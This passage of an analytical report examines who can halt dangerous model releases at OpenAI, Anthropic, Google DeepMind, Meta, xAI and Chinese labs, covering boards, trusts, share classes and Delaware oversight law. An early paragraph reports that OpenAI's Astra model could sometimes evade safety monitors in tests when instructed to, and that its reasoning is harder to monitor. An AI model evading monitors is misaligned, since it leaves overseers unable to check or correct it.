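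These statements don't rule out a role for the committee. OpenAI had said that management would brief the committee on major releases, and it would be very strange if nobody had told it about the first model at the Critical level. It may have asked for some of the pauses, or approved all of them. But the executives' choice to slow down is little evidence either way on whether the committee could have forced them to.

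OpenAI chose to release Astra, although it acknowledged that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model could sometimes evade the monitors in tests where researchers told it to. It also said that the model was better aligned and far more resistant to misuse. Directors could reasonably have accepted that tradeoff, provided they left revenue out of the decision, but no public record shows whether they discussed it in those terms.

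OpenAI had meant to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached a Critical level, since the existing version didn't set out safeguards for one. Not For Private Gain noted in early September that the company had classified Astra as Critical without making the update. OpenAI had promised in August to revise the framework, and it did describe the safeguards it was using. But the committee that can require precautions beyond the company's own thresholds could have insisted on written standards first, and it is not known whether it tried.

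### The critics' case and OpenAI's defence

Staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote Not For Private Gain's September report. They opposed the restructuring, but they rate OpenAI as compliant on keeping the Foundation's power over directors and on the committee's authority to halt releases, and they call Kolter's testimony encouraging.

The coalition's most convincing complaint is about staff. The SSC's directors are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give out grants. By early September the Foundation also had no chief executive. At the trial Taylor called the charity a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may sound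 worse than he intended. But a handful of directors with other jobs will struggle to challenge a large technical organisation if they depend on it for all their analysis.

The coalition also objects that Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers, significant enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. That gives them a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI's managers, though hardly a decisive one.

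The coalition's claim that OpenAI is "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule is weaker. The coalition bases this rating largely on the Hugging Face attack, which it considers foreseeable and avoidable. But poor precautions don't prove that any director weighed shareholders' money against safety, because people who cared only about the mission could have made the same errors. The coalition itself says that much of the relevant information isn't public.

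In the week of the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's two formal requests are now some evidence that it has, at least on the timing of releases.

OpenAI defends the overall structure in *Built to benefit everyone*, calling it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It treats the overlap between the boards as a strength that keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. When the Foundation appointed Christiano, it called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance is stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. His appointment answers much of the complaint about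 the missing second Foundation-only director, but it doesn't give the committee staff.

### Musk's lawsuit and the planned share listing

Elon Musk asked a federal court for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director (Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*), and he also sought to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The dismissal left the structure in place without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*).

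In June OpenAI confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO) but said it hadn't decided on the timing. Selling ordinary shares to the public wouldn't by itself change who appoints the directors, because that right belongs to the Class N shares. The Foundation would lose control only if its board gave up those shares, agreed to weaken their rights or approved new shares with enough votes to rival theirs. California would get 21 days' notice of any change of control or material weakening of the Class N rights. But most members of the Foundation's board, which would have to consent, are also directors of the company seeking the money. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

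A listing could also make those powers harder to use. Public shareholders who can't vote on directors can still sell their shares when a model is late. A falling price would hurt employees whose savings are in the company, as well as the Foundation, which by September held a stake worth close to $200 billion. The committee's members must ignore all of this when they decide whether a model is safe, but they would be able to see the cost of each delay in the share price.

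However, a listed company has to disclose more than a private one. Ten state attorneys general have already asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before an offering, Dunya News reported. The public filing might reveal the terms of the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, including which decisions that right covers.

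## What power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. The trustees can pick and remove some of the people who can stop the release of a model or dismiss the chief executive, but they can't do either themselves.

For years, outsiders had to piece together the trust's powers from company posts and an old charter. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and before selling shares to the public it had to publish a prospectus explaining who controls the company. The prospectus settled some old arguments about the trust and confirmed that the seven founders would hold more votes than all other shareholders combined.

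### The trustees and their special share

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. After an early funding round, it created a class of stock, Class T, that only the trust holds. Class T stock has no economic rights and no vote on ordinary shareholder business, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its purpose is to let the trustees elect and remove certain directors. They gained this power in stages, based on dates and on how much money the company had raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They were due to be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027.

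The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Anthropic has announced the appointments of Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs.

Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so management can comment on a candidate before the trustees decide. Each term lasts a year, which means a trustee who falls out with the others could soon lose the seat.

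### Four seats out of seven

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out who held each seat in early October, six weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing.

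| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| 2 | Common shareholders | Voting shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Preferred shareholders | Voting shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | Yasmin Razavi |

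Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in Donald Trump's White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement about Liddell that the trust had appointed him, so loops inferred this by elimination.

The vacancy mattered because the trust's board majority is only one seat. Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust hadn't replaced him five months later. That left three trust appointees and three other directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so his side would have won if the board had split along those lines. He couldn't have used the tie-breaking vote where he had a conflict of interest, which presumably would have included a vote on his own job.

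Even with all four seats filled, the trust's control may be incomplete. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls one of the seats "trickier" than the rest. Because the trust's directors would have a majority of only one, any condition on who may fill that seat could decide whether the trust controls the board.

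### What the trustees could do about a dangerous model

If the safety tester in the invented case told a trustee that the chief executive was about to release a model that had failed a test, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors to halt the release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt such a release itself. If Anthropic's directors refused, the trustees could replace the four they elect, and the new majority could then order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* also concludes that the trust has authority over the chief executive only through the board.

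A week is very little time to find four new directors willing to overrule the management of a company they have just joined. The trustees' power to replace directors is better suited to a slow problem, such as a board that keeps deferring to executives. Even unused, the power could lead directors to listen more carefully to the trustees' advice, because they know the trustees can remove them.

The trustees would first have to hear about the failed test. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. These notices would warn the trustees before the technology or the company passed to someone else, but they wouldn't help with a dangerous model that Anthropic planned to release in the normal way.

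The trust's board appointees are a more promising source of power. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so the directors who look most closely at safety don't work for the chief executive. But they are part-time outsiders, and like OpenAI's committee they depend on staff to bring them the right information.

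Management also has a say in who joins the board. Because the trust controls most of the seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust's control was meant to make the board more independent, but it has also allowed an executive to help choose directors. The trust still elects its own four directors.

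### Who can overrule the trustees?

The longest-running complaint about the trust is that stockholders could get rid of it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Anthropic deliberately gave stockholders a way to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend the arrangement. First, the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Second, the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Third, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change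 on its own. The article calls this last route a "failsafe" against the trustees and says the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

The failsafe has a reasonable purpose. Without it, five people who choose their own successors and have no money at stake could make bad decisions for years, and nobody could vote them out. But a trust meant to resist shareholders is much weaker if they can abolish it, so its power depends heavily on how many of them have to agree.

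*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another LessWrong post, sets out voting thresholds from an older charter. Changing the trust's stock required one of two stockholder approvals. The first combined a set share of the founders' voting stock, at least half of the Series A preferred stock (held by early investors) and at least 75 per cent of the other voting preferred stock. The second was 85 per cent of all voting power, excluding the trust's own. At least 75 per cent of the directors also had to agree. On a board of five that means four directors, so any two directors elected by the trust could have blocked a change to the charter.

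That protection covered only the charter, and the trust also operates under a separate trust agreement. In the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no clause that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any means of dismantling the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October. The trust also appeared to have signed a Voting Agreement, still secret at that time, which might have restricted its choice of directors.

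The listing gave Anthropic's founders extra voting power through a single Class F share, which they hold through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a majority decides, so four people can control the result. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes.

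The Class F share doesn't count in the election of the trust's four directors, but it lets the founders choose the other three. Employees who aren't founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. Zvi writes that the number an employee gets depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. He reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

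If he is right, the trust is now better protected against outside investors than against the people who work at Anthropic. That suits a trust meant mainly to keep profit from being the company's only consideration. The protection is much less useful if the danger comes from the executives, because the founders include both the chief executive and the president. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman, whereas Anthropic's employees could support their chief executive by voting, though they would need the founders to join them.

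Once most of the founders have left, the Class F and Class E shares will expire, and Zvi expects that the trust will then run the company. The board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would stop a hostile buyer from replacing every director at once. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock, and its directors would still have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose. But Zvi thinks the founders' control will last until well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the trust could gain its greatest power too late to influence the decisions it was set up for.

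### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google cannot gain control of Anthropic by voting their shares. Both receive Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one and generally gains one only when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. Each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and critics have long worried that investors of this size could control the company whatever its charter allowed. Even before the listing, the two companies' shares did not count towards any supermajority to rewrite the trust's rules, according to a statement quoted in an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Rijo (2026) adds in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake may not exceed 12 per cent.

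Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its job offer to OpenAI's staff helped defeat the board. Amazon and Google have a different kind of influence because they supply much of the computing power Anthropic needs. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Zvi. Rijo found that Google can also make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and missed a target, it could lose money it had planned to spend on computers.

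Anthropic could probably survive that loss. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised another $81.3 billion from the public. But it has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within a year, so a long pause would be hard to pay for even if no investor objected. The trust's design keeps investors from voting, but it doesn't reduce the bills Anthropic has to pay whether or not it releases a model.

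### Have the trustees used their power?

The trustees have appointed board members, including Narasimhan. Daniela Amodei praised his record of bringing more than 35 new medicines through one of the world's most heavily regulated industries. Unlike most technology executives, he has had to wait for a regulator's permission to sell a product. Trustees without shares also have less reason than the founders to favour a quick release. Each founder holds more than 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, though they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

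The trust's record is weaker on speed and technical knowledge. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, left the trust to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Jason Matheny left over a possible conflict of interest. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* describes them as the trust's two AI safety experts, but the trust had replaced neither by the end of May 2024. Zvi concluded in 2026 that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

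This criticism seems fair. Trustees need to know when an executive's explanation of a safety test is inadequate, even if they don't need to run the tests themselves. People with experience in health, diplomacy and business can ask good questions about incentives and process, but they will find it harder to judge whether a particular safeguard works. Neither they nor their appointees have a public record of challenging Anthropic over a safeguard.

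### The pledge to pause

The clearest test of the Trust's power so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

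Under the previous policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed any change, and the board had to approve it in consultation with the trust. The trustees could therefore give their opinion but had no veto. The directors they had elected could vote, and the trustees could have replaced those directors afterwards. There is no public sign that the trustees tried to reverse the change, and their advice to the board isn't public.

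Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace. A trustee with no shares could sincerely accept that argument, so the trustees' apparent acquiescence doesn't prove that they were powerless. But the change removed one of the company's most important limits on itself, and the trust, which is supposed to represent the public's interest, gave no public account of its view. It could publish its advice on such changes without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

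The argument about competitors also appears in the prospectus. As Zvi reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Dario Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing, when he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident the systems are safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

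If Anthropic had doubts about a model while a competitor was close behind, Amodei's promise would require a delay, but the policy might not. The board would have to choose between the two, and the trust's four directors could insist on the delay if they all voted together.

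## Who checks the founders and parent companies behind Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

One or two founders have enough votes to choose the whole board at Meta, Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind) and SpaceX (which owns xAI). Their power comes mostly from shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic partly copied this structure. Anthropic's founders hold just over half the votes on ordinary business, but a separate trust elects most of its directors. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no such trust.

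### Ten votes per share

Founders usually get their extra votes from a second class of shares that carry ten votes each, while the public buys shares with one vote or none.

Alphabet has three classes of stock. The table uses share counts for 6 April 2026. The Class C count comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from corporate filings, and the others come from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

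| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Votes held by Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.82 billion | 1 | 5.82 billion | Almost none |
| B | 0.84 billion | 10 | 8.36 billion | 7.48 billion |
| C | 5.46 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12.12 billion | | 14.18 billion | 7.48 billion (52.7%) |

Page and Brin, who founded Google, together own about 748 million Class B shares, or 6.2 per cent of all Alphabet shares. Their full economic stake may be larger, because the proxy statement doesn't list holdings of non-voting Class C stock. Each Class B share carries ten votes, which gives the two founders 52.7 per cent of the votes. They would have about 11 per cent if Class B shares carried one vote each.

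Page has 27.4 per cent of Alphabet's votes and Brin has 25.3 per cent, so neither can win a vote if everyone else opposes him. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C stock, so it can issue more shares every year without reducing the founders' control.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. The lab's founders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one, The Wall Street Journal reported that year. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Demis Hassabis, who runs the combined Google DeepMind, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

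Google DeepMind reviews its models through internal councils. Senior executives lead its Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews models before release, based partly on tests by staff outside the team that built them. Shane Legg, one of the lab's founders, leads an AGI Safety Council that deals with extreme risks. Under the company's safety framework, these councils or a Google-wide one approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold.

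The council members probably understand the models better than most outside directors could, but they are employees who rank below Hassabis and Pichai. The independence that DeepMind's founders wanted would have mattered most in a dispute between the lab and its parent. If Pichai wanted to release a model that Hassabis thought unsafe, Hassabis could object or resign, but he has no known legal right to stop the release.

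Alphabet's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, provided that Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who control the company, didn't object. Seven of the ten directors are independent by stock exchange standards, and Pichai holds well under one per cent of the votes, so he couldn't vote them out. Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019 and don't run the company day to day.

The directors might still not hear about the problem. In October 2025 the board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee can question any employee and read any record, which is better access than most boards give themselves. It met once in 2025. Its three members also make up the Audit Committee, and they work in investment and corporate management.

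Alphabet says the committee covers risks related to AI "as needed" and that the full board regularly discusses AI strategy. The committee met once in its first three months, which isn't alarming, but its vague remit is more of a concern. A failed safety test could easily look like a technical matter that needn't go to a committee on legal and operational risk. Shareholders who wanted a clearer remit also complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the committees' charters that same month. The board replied that its broad categories already cover both.

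### Mark Zuckerberg's majority at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls more than 61 per cent of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors, quotes Meta's warning to investors that his majority limits their ability to "influence corporate matters".

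Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows the effect in the results of its annual meeting in May. About one in six of the shares represented were ten-vote Class B shares, which carried two-thirds of the votes. All twelve directors won easily, but if every Class B vote went to the board's candidates, about 56 per cent of the other votes were withheld from one of them, John Elkann, head of the investment company Exor.

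Meta's directors can legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his shareholder votes to replace them, so a dismissal would last only if he accepted it. OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 because staff and a major investor turned against it. Zuckerberg could overturn his own dismissal even if every employee and every other investor supported Meta's board.

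Meta doesn't appear to have a board committee devoted to frontier AI. Its Audit and Risk Oversight Committee deals with major risks across the company, from accounting to cybersecurity. Under the safety framework Meta published in 2025, an internal leadership team decided whether to release a model, without separate board approval.

### From benefit corporation to rocket company

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form much like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported in August 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable mission. The change removed a public promise that critics could have held Musk to, but it probably made little practical difference, because he controlled xAI and usually only a company's shareholders or directors can enforce a benefit corporation's duty to the public.

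xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. In its filings for a stock market listing, SpaceX set out terms that give him more protection than Zuckerberg has.

Before the offering, Musk held 12.3 per cent of SpaceX's ordinary Class A shares and 93.6 per cent of its ten-vote Class B shares, which together gave him 85.1 per cent of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Class B shareholders, voting separately, elect a majority of the board. Even if SpaceX issued enough Class A shares to end Musk's overall majority, he would still choose most of the directors as long as he held most of the Class B votes.

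Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, Fortune (2026) reported. A group of officials who oversee investment funds objected in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he could lose his job only by voting against himself. The terms also restrict the directors, whereas the board of Alphabet or Meta could at least dismiss the chief executive and force the founders to respond in public.

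Shareholders also have very little chance of suing. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* explains that SpaceX is based in Texas, where a company may bar lawsuits from shareholders who together hold less than 3 per cent of its stock. At SpaceX's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 3 per cent would be worth $45 billion. At Tesla, Musk's car company, a shareholder with nine shares won a ruling that cancelled Musk's pay package, although an appeal later restored it. SpaceX also requires investors to take disputes to private arbitration individually. Ann Lipton, a law professor, told Mint that the company was closing off "every possible avenue for shareholders to have any influence at all". This slightly overstates the case, because shareholders can still sell their stock.

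SpaceX's directors oversee rockets, satellites, a social network and an AI lab, so even directors who were free to challenge Musk would have many concerns besides the safety of xAI's models. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that the combined business lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

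Outsiders know much less about who could overrule the leaders of Chinese labs. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. Chinese company records that journalists examined in early 2025 indicated that he was the controlling owner. DeepSeek hasn't explained who else, if anyone, must approve a release.

Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, discloses more because its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. A partnership of its senior managers can nominate a majority of its directors. The Chinese state also has power over these companies. It requires a security assessment before a public chatbot launches, and a state-backed investor with a 1 per cent stake in one of ByteDance's main Chinese businesses appointed a director there. It isn't clear whether officials use these powers to reduce the risks of frontier models or mainly to control what chatbots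 tell people.

### What shareholders asked for

Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta voted on several proposals about AI in 2026. Neither company publishes results by class of share, so the table gives estimates of support among ordinary investors. The Alphabet estimates subtract Page and Brin's 7.48 billion votes, assuming they cast all of them against each proposal. Zuckerberg's exact vote count at the Meta meeting isn't public, so the Meta estimates subtract all 3.42 billion Class B votes represented there. Those are about 61 per cent of all Meta votes, which is close to his reported share.

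| Proposal in 2026 | Support as counted | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: put AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 9% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 31% |
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 10.1% | 33% |
| Meta: assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
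| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 79% |
| Meta: end the dual-class structure | 26.4% | 85% |

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives higher estimates for Alphabet, including 96 per cent for equal voting, because it excludes all Class B shares, not only the two founders'. Other insiders, such as the director John Doerr, also hold Class B shares.

The founders' votes clearly decided the proposals on voting rights, but the proposals on AI would all have failed even without those votes. The Alphabet proposal most closely related to safety, from a Canadian church pension plan, asked the Audit Committee to oversee the responsible development of AI. It did worst of the five, with fewer than one in ten votes in favor even when the founders' votes are excluded. Some investors may have accepted the board's answer that its committees already do this work. The proposals were also only requests,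 and none would have let anyone halt a dangerous model.

Giving ordinary shareholders more power would therefore probably not have led to much more oversight of AI in 2026. But it would have let them remove a founder who behaved recklessly, if they cared enough to do so.

### Can founder control protect safety?

Companies usually say that giving founders extra votes lets them pursue a long-term vision, as Fortune (2026) noted when SpaceX was considering the idea. Alphabet argues that its structure "insulates us from short-term pressures" and allows large, slow investments such as its work on AI. The same argument applied to safety is that a founder who can't lose his job can hold back a risky model for six months while the share price falls, which a chief executive who answers to impatient investors might not dare to do.

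Zuckerberg kept spending on virtual reality, tens of billions of dollars in all, despite complaints from many of Meta's investors. A founder who felt as strongly about safety could accept similar losses. But Alphabet defends its structure as a way to take "calculated risks" for higher long-term returns, and a company can take those risks with safety too.

The three companies' conduct gives the argument little support. Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but kept it from the general public, partly out of caution. The New York Times reported that within weeks of ChatGPT's success, Pichai had brought Page and Brin back into discussions about AI products. Google opened its own chatbot to the public in March 2023. The pressure that mattered was competition, and the founders' votes couldn't protect Google from it.

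Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children until Reuters asked about the rules in August 2025. There is no public evidence that shareholders had demanded this, and Zuckerberg could have ignored them if they had. xAI's record is worse. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler on X, and the company released a new version the same week without publishing safety test results. xAI had no public shareholders then, so stock market pressure can't explain the hurry.

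These cases don't prove that founder control makes a lab less careful. OpenAI has also been in a hurry under a nonprofit's control, and outsiders can't count the releases that founders quietly delayed. But a founder's votes protect a reckless decision just as well as a cautious one. Musk has so much control of SpaceX, which now owns his AI lab, that he can't be thrown out. He seemed to recognise the problem in July 2025, when he told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough power there to keep the company going in a good direction, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out ...", Mint reported.

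## What must directors know and do about AI safety?

Directors who are free to challenge a founder or chief executive must still decide when to do it, and the law mostly leaves that decision to them. Delaware law, which governs most of the boards described so far, requires directors to make an honest effort to find out about the company's most serious risks, but it doesn't require them to make good decisions about safety.

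### Freedom to be cautious or careless

Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court won't overturn a board's decision just because it turned out badly, provided the directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith. The rule would protect a board that held back a model for six months and lost a great deal of money. It would also protect one that read about a failed safety test, discussed it properly and approved the release anyway.

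In April 2026, a Delaware judge applied the rule to the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas, the successful chief executive of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain. Demoulas had resisted giving the directors information and had paid employees about $15 million in bonuses without the board's knowledge, according to Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal*. The directors also feared that he would organise a repeat of the damaging 2014 staff walkout. The judge held that they could act on a credible risk without waiting for the harm. Demoulas had to prove that most of the directors had acted in bad faith, and he failed, according to CBS News' *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas* (2026).

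OpenAI's directors had similar complaints about Sam Altman in 2023. They ran a charity, so the precedent doesn't fit them exactly, but it suggests that a company board in their position would face little risk of losing in court. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Market Basket's had the backing of the chief executive's three sisters, who controlled the board and wanted him gone. Meta's directors would lack such backing against their chief executive, because he is the controlling shareholder.

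### Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream

A 1996 Delaware ruling, *Caremark*, sets the main limit on directors' freedom. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company and then to oversee it, but they are liable only for sustained or systematic failures, as Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) explains. Shareholders enforce the duty through a derivative suit, suing the directors on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

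For two decades the standard seemed almost impossible to meet. That began to change in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died in a 2015 outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, that came from the company's plants. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its existing shareholders, according to Justia's *Products Liability Opinion Summaries*.

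Tests had allegedly found listeria in Blue Bell's facilities from 2013 on. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. The minutes suggested that directors heard some good news about food safety while the bad test results stayed with management.

The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed. It held that a court can infer bad faith if a board made no effort to stay informed about "a compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", as quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so food safety was clearly such an issue. The company had argued that it followed federal food regulations. The court replied that this didn't show the directors themselves were monitoring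 food safety, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019).

The ruling didn't find the directors liable. A committee of the board then investigated the claims, took over the lawsuit and handed it back to the shareholder's estate in 2024. Blue Bell argued that a $60 million settlement in a separate lawsuit over the outbreak had released it from these claims, but a judge rejected that argument in December 2025. The Chancery Court, Delaware's main court for company disputes, scheduled a five-day trial for February 2026, more than a decade after the deaths. Bloomberg Government called it the first trial to test the limits of oversight claims.

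### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's shareholders sued the directors, and the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claims proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021).

According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board didn't discuss it regularly, and managers decided for themselves what to tell the directors about it. The judge also accepted that the first crash was a red flag, which the directors had allegedly ignored. They had treated it largely as a publicity problem and kept the aircraft flying. In a sentence quoted by JD Supra, the judge wrote that "the Board publicly lied about if and how it monitored the 737 MAX's safety."

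The directors settled for $237.5 million before trial. Their insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing, so the case probably hurt the directors' reputations more than their finances. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to hear certain employees' concerns and to add a director with safety experience. Those two changes directly address the board's lack of information and may have been worth more than the payment.

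### Why most claims fail

Courts ask whether directors tried to monitor a risk, but not usually how well the monitoring worked. WilmerHale's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019) notes that judges have dismissed claims even when illegal or harmful conduct escaped a company's controls. The Chancery Court eventually dismissed a claim over sexual harassment at McDonald's because the board had tried to improve the company's culture.

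A 2022 case about the software company SolarWinds is a closer parallel to AI. Hackers had used the company's software to break into its customers' systems. SolarWinds' board had given committees responsibility for cybersecurity, but the full board allegedly heard nothing about it for more than two years. The Chancery Court considered this poor oversight but dismissed the case, partly because the company had a reporting system, though a weak one, and partly because nobody alleged that the directors had let the company break the law.

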